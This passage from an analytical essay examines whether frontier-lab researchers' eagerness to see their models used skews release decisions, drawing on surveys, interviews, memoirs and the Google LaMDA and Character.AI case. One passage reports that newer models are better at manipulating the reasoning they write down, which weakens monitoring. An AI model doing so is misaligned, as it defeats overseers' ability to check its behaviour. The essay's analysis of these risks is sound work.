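Researchers can feel pressure to deploy even when there is little money in it. This pressure comes largely from careers, which makes it harder to tell whether someone wants credit or users. If reviewers prefer papers about deployed systems, a person who cares only about credit will push for deployment as hard as one who loves having users. The same difficulty would arise at a frontier lab that promotes people for shipped products. The remedy there would be unusually simple, because the lab could promote people for good work on models it decides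 to withhold.

Wilder and Zhou make an argument but do not measure how many researchers behave this way. Their examples also come from a field where a typical deployment is much smaller than the release of a frontier model.

### Optimism about AI as a whole

A team at University College London ran the largest of these surveys in summer 2024, asking AI researchers about their values and their hopes for the technology. The team published the first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that one aim was to find out whether technology companies' priorities were representative of researchers' opinions.

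Tech Brew (2025) reported that, of 4,260 respondents, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the survey team, argues that the survey shows little of the fear of extinction common in headlines.

These figures support the rival explanation that people argue for release because they sincerely believe the product will do good. If over half of researchers are optimistic about AI, a lab could easily find staff who favour a launch without being especially attached to the model. But a researcher's opinion of AI as a whole is weak evidence of their opinion on releasing a particular system. Someone who expects great benefits from AI in medicine might still want to withhold a model that can hack into banks.

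The survey also covered researchers around the world, so its average may not reflect the views of the much smaller group at frontier labs. Tech Brew pointed out that the survey took place before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. The survey also came about two years before Mythos Preview and Astra. Researchers who thought in 2024 that the benefits outweighed the risks may have since changed their minds about either.

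### A question that would test the hypothesis

None of these surveys linked researchers' wish to see a model used with their judgement about whether to release it. A better survey could start with the method from *The Price of Silence* and offer frontier-lab researchers two imaginary jobs with the same computing power, freedom to publish and expected public benefit. Outsiders would use the researcher's own models at the first lab, but only colleagues' models at the second. The extra salary a researcher wanted to take the second job would roughly measure how much they wanted to see their own work used.

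The survey would then need to connect this wish to risk. It could describe a finished model and its test results, then ask whether the lab should release it to everyone, give it to selected customers, keep it for staff or shelve it. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would read that their own team had built the model, and the rest that another team had. Everyone would also estimate the chance of serious harm. If the imagined builders chose release more often but gave the same estimates as the others, that would suggest eagerness, while lower estimates would suggest optimism. The survey could also vary whether the release would earn money and whether a rival had already launched a similar model, to compare the strength of those motives.

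The questions in a survey on release would need to describe a model's benefits as concretely as its dangers. Some critics of another large survey of AI researchers felt that it pushed people towards worry. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to the survey's focus on how much to worry and called for careful analysis of the risks instead. A survey on release would also need to be anonymous, because staff may hesitate to tell their employer that they would hold back its next product.

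Getting enough answers would also be hard. If each person judged one model, the survey would need roughly 800 people to have a good chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points, such as 45% versus 55% in favour of release. At Zhang and colleagues' response rate, that would take about 4,700 invitations. At Aiken and colleagues' rate, it would take 20,000, which is probably more than the number of researchers at frontier labs. Asking each person to judge several models would reduce the number of people needed.

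A more serious problem is that reading a paragraph about a model can't give people the attachment that comes from working on it for a year. Even if participants who imagined being builders answered like everyone else, real builders might still be biased. A better study would take two teams that are each about to finish a real model, give both teams the same test results, and have everyone estimate the risk of both models.

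Suppose Team A puts the risk of its own model at 2% and of Team B's at 7%, while Team B puts its own at 5% and Team A's at 4%. Each team rates its own model's risk two percentage points lower than the other team does. This gap may reflect bias, even though Team B rates its own model as the riskier one. Comparing the two teams' estimates for the same model cancels out any real difference in risk between the models.

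The gap could still mean that builders know something reassuring that isn't in the test results. To check, the lab could also ask the teams to forecast outcomes it can count later, such as how many times outside testers get past each model's safeguards in the first month, and then see whose forecasts were closer.

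## What reasons do lab staff give for building and releasing, and do they hold up?

Interviews and memoirs get closer to the frontier labs than most surveys do, because they include some of the people who build the models. They also let people explain their own motives, which is useful but can mislead. Someone who wants a model released because they made it can usually give an interviewer a nobler reason, and may well believe it.

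Lab staff tend to give three reasons for building and releasing models. They say that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, that somebody else will build it anyway, and that releasing models is how people learn to make them safe.

### What researchers expect labs to do

Field and colleagues interviewed the 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and most of the others were academics. The table shows how many interviews included each main argument about whether labs would release AI that can speed up AI research.

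| Prediction | Argument | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keep internal | A release would help competitors | 12 |
| Keep internal | Labs need their computing power for research | 10 |
| Keep internal | Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| Release | Labs need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Release | Governments would step in to prevent secrecy | 7 |
| Release | Some companies' business or culture favours openness | 6 |
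| Release | Outside customers will find uses that the lab can't | 4 |
| Release | Secrets leak anyway | 3 |

Computing power is scarce, and serving customers takes up chips that researchers could use for experiments. This gives researchers a selfish reason to oppose a release and puts them in competition with builders who want users. One former frontier-lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

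The interviewers began by asking each person about their motivation, but the paper doesn't report the answers. Those answers might have been the most useful part of the interviews for testing the pull toward deployment.

Field and colleagues give two figures for how many people expected secrecy. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable coding and research models to themselves. In the body of the paper, the figure is ten of the 20 people with a clear view. Of the other ten, four expected a public release of models that can do AI research, and six gave mixed answers.

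The paper never reconciles these figures. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, since a person can expect labs to hold back more than they used to and still think that some will release. But adding all six people with mixed answers raises the lower figure only to 16, so the higher one must include at least one person whom the body of the paper counts as unclear or as expecting a release. The methods may also have differed. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, while Anthropic's model Claude helped sort people into the categories behind the lower figure. The lower figure is safer to use because the paper explains where it came from.

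There was only one human coder, so nobody could check how often two readers would have agreed. The sample also wasn't random. Ten of the 25 people came through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme, so worried people may make up a larger share of the sample than of the labs' staff.

### How staff explain their own work

Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley culture, asked lab researchers more directly why they build AI. In 2026 she told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she had spoken off the record with researchers from frontier labs for about an hour each. Their most common answer was that AI will end disease and make everyone richer, and that this is worth the risk. Many also thought that somebody was bound to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can, so they might as well help make it safer and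 own a share of it. A few influential people in the wider AI world didn't much mind whether humans stayed in control.

Sun didn't mention anyone who simply wanted to see their own work used. This counts against the hypothesis a little more than Field and colleagues' forecasts do, because Sun asked people about themselves. But she asked why they build AI, not why they would release a particular model. Some were also her friends, and people may be more willing to say they want to cure disease than that they want users.

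Sun's account gives more support to money as a motive. Young workers in Silicon Valley half-joke about a "permanent underclass" of people who will own no part of AI when it takes their jobs. She told 80,000 Hours that this fear had led many of them to seek work at a lab. A friend of hers, a Berkeley PhD student, said that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to seek the same kind of job. This is hearsay, but it suggests that owning shares matters to many recruits.

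Sun thinks personal beliefs matter in AI because so few people build frontier models. Her examples include an executive's belief that restricts use. Anthropic doesn't sell to China because of chief executive Dario Amodei's beliefs about authoritarian governments.

The clearest first-person account of builder identity comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025. In his memoir *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), he calls the launch of Codex, a coding agent, one of the highlights of his career. He came back early from paternity leave to work on it and was up until 11 or midnight most nights. The team launched Codex seven weeks after writing the first line of code. Over the next 53 days, Codex proposed 630,000 publicly visible changes to software. French-Owen calculated the number per engineer on the team, and wasn't sure he had ever worked on anything with so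 much impact.

French-Owen measured success by number of uses, and he says launching a great product was one of his three aims in joining. None of this shows that he or his colleagues misjudged a risk. Months before the sprint began, OpenAI had set a goal of launching a coding agent, and French-Owen remembers pressure from a fast-growing market. He had founded a software company before he joined, so he probably brought his love of launches with him. That fits the idea that labs attract builders better than the idea that labs turn people into builders.

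French-Owen also describes researchers who act as "mini-executives" and pick their own projects. Three or four prototypes of Codex existed before the company decided to push for a launch. Choosing their own projects would give builders the kind of early influence that Sauermann and Cohen's work on inventors suggested, because the company's leaders can only launch what somebody has chosen to build.

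More systematic evidence comes from outside the frontier labs. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents, programs that can take actions such as changing a file or looking up a customer's account. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product and explained the order. They prioritized risks that could make the agent work badly (14 developers), put users off (13), cause serious failures in use (12) or break regulations (11). They gave less attention to wider harms such as job losses.

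The developers gave practical reasons for not addressing some risks. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that safeguards require, 12 mentioned worse performance and 9 mentioned lack of time. One said that the more developers limit an agent's tools, the less valued it becomes. This looks like the resistance to cuts that Baer and Brown found among people who felt an idea was theirs, but the developer may just be right about what customers want.

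Fifteen of the 35 developers said their responsibility for a risk was limited, often because another team had built the part that caused it. One called himself "the tech guy" and left the rest to the organisation. A person may therefore feel that a product is theirs without feeling responsible for its risks.

Lee and colleagues connect this habit to interview studies of responsible AI from before AI agents, including Orr and Davis (2020) and Rakova and colleagues (2021). Practitioners in those studies often spread ethical responsibility across many people and organisations, which left it unclear who had to act. People can behave this way without being strongly attached to a product. The IBM developers had all worked on reducing risks, so they may have been more careful than most, and IBM's pressures differ from a frontier lab's.

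### "The benefits outweigh the harms"

This reason justifies releasing a model now only if the benefits are large, they outweigh the harms after accounting for how likely those harms are, and waiting would do more harm than good.

Some of the benefits are almost certainly real. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, is proud of ChatGPT's ability to give health information, which people close to him have found helpful. His pride seems to come from the product's use as well as its design, so it may reflect builder identity as well as sincere belief.

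Estimates of the harm vary far more. Sun told 80,000 Hours that it isn't unusual for lab researchers to put the chance that AI kills everyone at around 10%. Anyone who accepts that estimate and still builds AI must expect enormous benefits, or think the risk would be much the same without their work.

A critic can accept that a model's benefits outweigh its harms and still object to the timing of its release. Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 10 a year for ten years and has a 3% chance of a failure that causes a loss of 500. The total benefit is 100 and the expected loss is 15, so releasing the model is much better than shelving it. But if six months of extra testing would cut the chance of failure to 1%, waiting would reduce the expected loss by 10 and forgo only 5 in benefits, so the lab should wait.

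Someone who wants an early release can reply that delay also harms people. A patient who dies in March can't benefit from a model released in September, and testers can always ask for another month. This is a good reply when the model awaiting release would help that patient, but often the benefits people have in mind would come from some future AI. The hope of curing cancer is a reason to keep developing AI for many years, but it gives little reason to release this year's coding model in spring rather than autumn.

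The lab could also give the model only to hospitals. French-Owen's memoir contains the best argument against restricting access this way. He admires OpenAI most for letting anyone use its models, even without an account, when it could have kept the best ones for companies with annual contracts. A lab that chooses its users also chooses who gets ahead. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed were worried about this kind of concentrated power, so people who aren't eager builders might make this argument too.

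But wide access doesn't ensure that everyone gains. Almost none of the lab researchers Sun spoke to knew what career advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old. Governments could tax the gains and compensate people who lose their jobs, but researchers can't promise that governments will. Many researchers own shares, so they are better protected than most people if that doesn't happen.

So this reason does much more to justify developing AI in general than to justify releasing a particular model on a particular date.

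### "Somebody else will build it anyway"

This argument assumes that a rival will soon have an equally capable system and that holding back wouldn't slow the rival down. It usually also assumes that the world is better off if one's own lab has such a system first. Researchers have some grounds for the assumptions about rivals. In 2022, for example, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months later.

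The trouble is that every lab can argue that somebody else will build the technology if it doesn't. *Inside Anthropic* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Amodei compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example, two labs each get 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. The labs' claim that somebody else will build it is then true largely because they all believe it.

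A lab that slows down alone still gets the worst result in this example, so racing can be a reasonable choice for one lab even when it leads to a bad outcome for all of them. Pachocki seems to accept this. He writes that OpenAI focuses on AI that can improve AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that he isn't calling faster progress the right choice for researchers collectively. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety standards.

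Support for binding rules is a good test of whether someone sincerely believes this argument. An agreement that really stopped everyone else would remove the reason to race, so a person who gives that reason should welcome it. Someone who opposes every such agreement may have another motive, or may think that rivals would cheat.

The argument is also weaker for an individual researcher. Someone who is easy to replace won't make a lab much safer by joining, while someone who is hard to replace might slow it down by staying away. Labs pay enormous sums to poach top researchers, which suggests that some are very hard to replace. A safety specialist can avoid this problem by making a lab much safer without speeding it up much. That is hard to do if Pachocki is right that progress on safety has generally been mixed up with progress on capability. One of his examples is training models on human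 feedback, which was also essential to making the first AI assistants.

Critics of Anthropic make a similar point about whole companies. Perrigo describes some who value its safety research but think its frontier models add to the pressure on everyone else. Amodei answers that a successful company can set standards its competitors then copy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish safety policies similar to Anthropic's, but these were voluntary, and competition could also lead labs to abandon them.

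The argument is also about building, and it only partly applies to release. Fear of rivals can also be a reason for secrecy, partly because competitors can train cheaper models on a released model's outputs. A rival's coming launch does make a lab's own launch less harmful. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model in three months, withholding this one prevents only about three months of harm. But that may be long enough to fix many of the security holes the model could exploit.

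### "Releasing is how we learn to make it safe"

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the case for iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated GPT-2 with great caution. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If progress is gradual, it argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment helps safety. OpenAI also wants to give society time to adapt and let people enjoy the benefits.

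Real use does reveal problems that tests miss. For example, after failures led OpenAI to pause staff access to its long-running model, the company used those failures to build new tests and a monitoring system before restoring access. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no small team can find everything that the internet will find once a model is public. He concludes that labs should set their limits cautiously, since outsiders will get more out of a model than its testers did. The limits of testing can therefore be a reason to release a model and learn more about it, or to hold it back because too little is known.

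It is less certain that lessons from one model apply to the next. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi objects to the assumption that future systems will resemble today's and remain mere tools. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive. Its main method for checking whether models behave well in new situations is to read the reasoning they write before they answer. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable with newer models, which can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating what they write.

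A defender of iterative deployment can answer that holding models back makes the public face bigger jumps in capability. If each new model is 10 points more capable than the last and labs release only every third one, the public must adapt to 30 points at once. Smaller steps are easier to adapt to, even if people learn less from them than OpenAI hopes. This answer is strong if labs will keep building whatever happens, but much weaker if they could slow the building as well.

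Somebody also has to act on the lessons. Nine of the 35 IBM developers said lack of time got in the way of reducing risks, and ten said business priorities did. A lab with the same constraints could learn a lot from each release but fix few of the problems it found before the next one.

Labs may also take too much reassurance from past releases. If each of twenty releases had carried a 14% chance of catastrophe, a lab would still have had about a 5% chance of getting through all twenty unharmed. Twenty releases without a catastrophe therefore can't, on their own, rule out a risk nearly that large, and the next model will be more capable than any of the twenty. A team that grows more confident after each quiet launch could be gathering evidence or could be slipping into the normalisation of deviance.

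Amodei makes a related argument that doesn't depend on release. He told Perrigo that the dangers of AI are "an empirical question", and that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems. If making AI safe turns out to be easy, he wants Anthropic to keep going and focus on preventing misuse. If it is hard, he wants the company to work on the breakthroughs that safety would require. If it is nearly impossible, he wants to gather very strong evidence and warn governments, which he didn't think he could credibly do in 2024.

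Much of this work can happen inside a lab. The argument supports building and testing a model, but a lab needs another reason to sell it. One financial reason is that sales fund the next model. Waiting for very strong evidence can also take too long, especially if the clearest evidence of a danger is the disaster itself. Amodei could reply that controlled tests can show a danger on a small scale first, as tests of cyberattacks already do.

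### Harms that can be undone and harms that can't

The case for learning from release is strongest when a lab can reverse the damage. If an update makes a chatbot flatter its users or write worse code, the company can restore the old version within days. Some of the IBM developers built reversibility into their agents, and one made sure that users could undo whatever the agent did. A few thousand mistakes may be acceptable in such a product if they help the developers improve it.

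A company can't undo a death, take back a stolen medical record, or recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after strangers have downloaded them. A lab could learn a great deal from an engineered epidemic, but nobody would accept that as a reason to risk one. For harms like these, people need to do most of the learning before release, in conditions where a failure can't spread.

Many harms fall in between. Blocking a criminal's account prevents the next attack but doesn't undo the last one. A company can change a chatbot that lonely people have come to depend on, but the change may hurt them.

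OpenAI partly accepts this. It writes that the risks of some future models may become unacceptable even given their benefits, and that it might then restrict a model to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only the tools or discoveries the model produced. Iterative deployment in this sense allows for never releasing a particular model to the public, so a builder can't cite it as a general right to launch.

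### When a smaller release teaches as much

A lab that starts with a small release will take longer to find rare mistakes. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in every million uses. The lab needs about three million uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A thousand testers who each use the model 100 times a day would reach that number in 30 days. A public product with 100 million uses a day would reach it in about 43 minutes.

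The public release is faster but does more damage. At 100 million uses a day, the model makes the mistake 100 times, so about 1,000 people are affected if the lab takes ten days to notice and fix it. If the lab needs the same ten days after a 30-day trial, the thousand testers will run into the mistake about four times in all. The extra month may not be worth it if the mistake is a broken spreadsheet, but it almost certainly is if the mistake is fatal.

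A limited trial only works if the testers resemble the eventual users. A thousand engineers won't use a model the way teenagers do, and a trial for trusted partners will include few criminals. The smallest useful release therefore depends on what the lab wants to find out.

| What the lab wants to learn | Smallest release likely to show it |
|---|---|
| Whether the model breaks rules during long tasks | Closely monitored use by staff |
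| Whether it helps a hospital or a bank's security team | A few chosen customers |
| How often it makes rare mistakes in ordinary use | Thousands of varied users over several weeks |
| How strangers will try to misuse it | Paid attackers first, then gradually wider access |
| How it changes schools, friendships or jobs | General use over several years |

General release has no good substitute for the last case in the table, because a trial can't show what happens when most of a school uses the same model. For misuse, a lab would probably learn more from a wider release than from hired attackers, but it would be learning from harm to real people. The other cases cover much of what labs usually mean by learning about safety, and labs could learn most of it from a limited release.

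OpenAI's other aim, to give society time to adapt, seems to need a public launch only in part. Sun told 80,000 Hours that Mythos, despite its limited release, was one of the things that led policymakers and charities to take advanced AI more seriously. She gave the same credit to Claude Code, which people could buy. A credible account of a withheld model can warn governments, but it can't give teachers or programmers practice in using it.

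### When a reason is convenient

All of these reasons are convenient for people who want to build and release AI, but they may still be true. A surgeon who earns money from an operation may be right that the patient needs it, but the patient should give the surgeon's opinion less weight and examine the scan more closely.

A builder's assurance that a model is safe can be much weaker evidence than a builder's request for a delay. Suppose 95% of a model's builders would call it safe if it were safe, and 80% would call it safe even if it weren't. Someone who thinks the model has a 50% chance of being safe should raise that estimate only to about 54% after hearing one builder call it safe. Now suppose 20% of builders would ask for a delay if the model were unsafe, but only 3% would if it were safe. A single request for a delay should then raise the listener's estimate that the model is unsafe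 from 50% to about 87%.

For the same reason, Pachocki's warnings deserve more weight than a colleague's enthusiasm. He writes that no lab has solved the safety problems well enough to responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, and that the need for defensive AI must not become "an excuse for recklessness". But warnings can also serve a company's interests. Perrigo mentions critics who think AI companies call for regulation because it would protect them from smaller competitors, which Amodei denies.

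A change of mind is harder to interpret. Joshua Achiam (2023), a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that in 2019 he had firmly opposed commercialising AI because he feared what the incentives would do to the company. He wrote this while defending the safety record of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and disclosed that he stood to gain financially from the company's success. People who stay at a company after losing such an argument may learn from experience that their fears were exaggerated, or they may get used to what they once opposed. They probably couldn't tell which had happened.

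It helps if people say in advance what would change their minds. Amodei did this when he described what Anthropic would do if safety proved nearly impossible, though the standard of "very strong evidence" is vague enough that a lab could always ask for more. A useful commitment would name a test, a result and a date. People should also apply the same reasoning to their rivals. Someone who defends their own lab's launch as a chance to learn, but calls a competitor's similar launch reckless, needs to point to a real difference between them.

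A lab that justifies its releases by what everyone will learn also has an obligation to share those lessons where it safely can. French-Owen saw many people working on safety at OpenAI, but wrote that the company hadn't published most of their work and should publish more. Labs can have good reasons for secrecy, since details of a weakness may help attackers.

The most revealing test of a stated reason for release is to offer the team what it says it wants without the launch. Suppose a team says it needs a general release to find out how its model fails. The lab could offer it a thousand varied users, a month of close monitoring and a published account of the results. A team that mainly wants to learn should accept, or explain what it could learn only from a general release. If it refuses and cites a competitor's launch instead, its first reason was probably a rationalisation, though competition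 could still be a good reason to release.

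## What happened when Google refused to release its chatbot?

The team behind Google's first powerful chatbot asked for a small release and later a big one, and the company refused both. Two of the main builders then quit, told colleagues that the refusals had frustrated them, and founded a company to make something similar. This is close to what one would expect if builders' wish to see their work used drives their behaviour. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report of March 2023, which also ran on Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Both builders declined interviews, so much of the report relies on what unnamed colleagues remembered.

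### From Meena to LaMDA

Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project. As a child he had dreamed of computers that could hold a convincing conversation, according to Noam Shazeer, the colleague who later quit with him. Some people at Google were nervous about chatbots. In 2016 users had goaded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into supporting Adolf Hitler, and Microsoft had to withdraw it.

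Outsiders first heard of Meena in January 2020, when *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) described a chatbot trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. People chatted with it about anything they liked, and judges assessed whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for humans and 56% for the best of the older chatbots.

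These scores don't measure safety. The team did filter out replies that might be toxic, but it gave nobody an incentive to provoke Meena, as users had done to break Tay. In one sample conversation, a person told Meena that they were quite depressed and asked it to cheer them up. It told a joke about a farmer who had lost his tractor, then got stuck on one about a scarecrow. The researchers printed this harmless-looking exchange as an example of repetition, but it also shows that people were already telling the chatbot how they felt.

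De Freitas is an author of that paper under the name Adiwardana (Google's page for the paper gives his name in full). In the blog post *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was not yet releasing a demo of Meena because of the challenges of safety and bias, but might release the model in the coming months. So one of the people who later quit had given the public reason for waiting. He may only have been passing on his managers' decision, or he may have agreed that Meena wasn't ready and expected the wait to be short.

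### Requests and refusals

Meena's team wanted to give the chatbot at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the Journal that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA.

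De Freitas and Shazeer pushed Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot. They also tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and the Assistant team ran some experiments with it. De Freitas and Shazeer later asked for a public demo, and executives again said no.

In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented LaMDA at the company's biggest annual conference. The audience saw two recorded conversations, in which it answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Few researchers ever get that much attention for a project, and De Freitas already had a well-publicised paper. Both men left before the end of the year anyway. If they had mainly wanted credit, Google had given them a fair amount of it, so their departure fits better with a wish for users. (The credit went mostly to Google, though, and a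 founder gets more of it than an employee does.)

Pichai personally asked the pair to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but didn't promise to release it. They incorporated their startup, Character Technologies, in November 2021. In a video interview posted in January 2023, Shazeer said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Pichai evidently knew that he might lose De Freitas and Shazeer, and he still didn't offer to release the chatbot. Google lost two valuable people because they wanted it released, but their wish didn't change what Google released.

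### What ChatGPT changed

Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, says the company dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. On 6 February 2023, Google announced that it was testing a chatbot called Bard, which drew on De Freitas and Shazeer's work, and that it hoped to release Bard widely within weeks. Google told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products. It wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement.

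Google's own researchers had failed for about two years to get its chatbot released, but Google announced Bard ten weeks after a rival's launch. In this case, competition had much more influence than the researchers did. Google could hardly have responded so quickly, though, without their years of work on LaMDA.

Google's earlier caution may have been sincere, even though the company later changed its mind. Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. The public had also learned from ChatGPT that chatbots make things up, so an embarrassing answer from Bard would do less damage than one from Meena in 2020. Still, Google cited excitement to explain its decision, and didn't say that Bard had passed a test LaMDA had failed.

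### What became of Character.AI

The startup released its product, Character.AI, in 2022. It lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as Socrates or a psychologist, or invent their own. By March 2023, investors valued the company at $1 billion although it had no revenue, according to *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders is the latest sign* (Goldman, 2024). Critics objected early on that users could create chatbots of Hitler and Saddam Hussein. Later they questioned whether teenagers should befriend chatbots or use them as therapists.

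In August 2024 Google hired back both founders of Character.AI and some of their research team. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts the price of the deal at $2.7 billion. Within months Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, Google and both founders. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself at the age of 14, and she blamed his intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. Other families filed suits alleging that the chatbots had given children sexual content or encouraged self-harm, suicide or violence.

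Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five of the cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story that Egypt Independent ran. The company had already barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, letting them make only one-off stories and videos.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The winning bid for the platform was just over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. A court will consider the sales on 7 and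 8 December. State investigations and private lawsuits continue, and 42 state attorneys general have objected to the terms on which users' chat histories would pass to the buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

Those five cases do not establish that Google was right to refuse. Because they were settled, no court decided whether the chatbots caused the harm, and a site full of invented companions is a different product from a chatbot inside Google Assistant. In its public explanation in 2020, Google mentioned safety and bias but not teenagers who grow attached to a character.

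The lawsuits are better evidence about who deals with the consequences of a release. The founders, who had most wanted a launch, had been gone for more than a year when Character.AI restricted its teenage users. They had left other people to work out the product's limits, which the company did only after families had sued.

### Why Google refused and why the builders left

Google cited safety, but current and former employees told the Journal that executives also feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising. Search ads brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. De Freitas and Shazeer were telling colleagues that chatbots would revolutionise how people search the internet, so Google's managers had good reason to be wary of a product that might replace its search engine.

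These motives overlap, because a company that fears bad headlines has a reason to prevent any harm that would cause them. The danger was also real. In February 2023 Microsoft had to limit the length of chats with its new Bing chatbot after users reported disturbing conversations. Google also argued that a research prototype is far from a product that people can safely use every day, and that it must be more careful than a small startup. That argument is self-serving but probably true, since a mistake in Google Assistant could have reached hundreds of millions of people.

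Google had both safety and commercial reasons for refusing, which affects how to interpret the resignations. If De Freitas and Shazeer believed that Google was mostly protecting its advertising, they could have left in frustration without ignoring any safety warning they took seriously. A lab that cites safety when it also has commercial reasons teaches its researchers to doubt the next safety refusal, even if that one is well founded.

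The founders had commercial motives too. Investors valued their company at $1 billion within 16 months of its incorporation, and startup founders usually hope for something like that. But money doesn't explain their earlier requests very well, because letting outside academics try a Google model would have earned its builders almost nothing. The simplest explanation may be that they wanted users while they were at Google, and that the chance of a fortune made it easier to leave when Google wouldn't let them have any. They also seem to have believed that chatbots would change the world, which would have led them to make the same requests.

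Their return to Google is harder to explain. By 2024 they had a product that millions of people used, yet they left it behind. Goldman describes startups struggling to pay for the computing power needed to train models, and Shazeer had told Forbes that he wanted to bring artificial general intelligence closer. Google could offer the computing power and a great deal of money. By then it could also offer far more users, because it had started releasing chatbots and put Shazeer in joint charge of Gemini, its main family of AI models.

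The Journal's report also doesn't give either man's estimate of how risky a release would have been, so they may have been eager to release the chatbot, optimistic about the risk, or both. The case is good evidence that builders can want a release badly enough to quit, but it isn't evidence that wanting one distorted their judgement.

### Google's departures in 2026

In June 2026 Shazeer left Google again, this time for OpenAI. In his announcement, quoted in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026), he praised both teams and called the decision difficult, but gave no reason for leaving Google.

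Huxiu's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese business outlet, offers a reason for Shazeer's move to OpenAI. It argues that Google's slow reviews, which involved several departments and could take months, had frustrated him since Meena, and that OpenAI's habit of launching quickly suited him better. If so, he left Google twice for the same reason. But this is the outlet's interpretation, and it also mentions an unrelated grievance, that Google had deleted some of his internal posts and restricted what he could say.

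Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* doesn't assign him a motive. It lists what top researchers generally weigh when choosing a lab, including money, computing power, the lab's chances of leading the field and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. The list doesn't include seeing their work released. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, which gave recruits a chance of larger gains than Google could offer.

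Other well-known people left around the same time. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced two days after Shazeer that he was going to Anthropic. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, later left to form a startup with three colleagues. On the same day, Demis Hassabis stepped down as the unit's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company. Google said the two moves weren't connected.

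Several Google employees, including DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner, said publicly that they had resigned over the company's April 2026 agreement to let the US military use its technology. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* cites half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees who thought poor morale was helping to delay new models. Some blamed the poor morale on the military deal, and others on feeling a step behind competitors.

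Google disputes this account. It says its AI staff left at a lower rate in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accept. Famous departures can therefore be a poor guide to how many people are leaving. Google also lost some of its best-known researchers in 2026 while it was releasing models regularly, so it is harder to be sure that a public demo of LaMDA would have kept De Freitas and Shazeer for long.

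### When the most optimistic group decides

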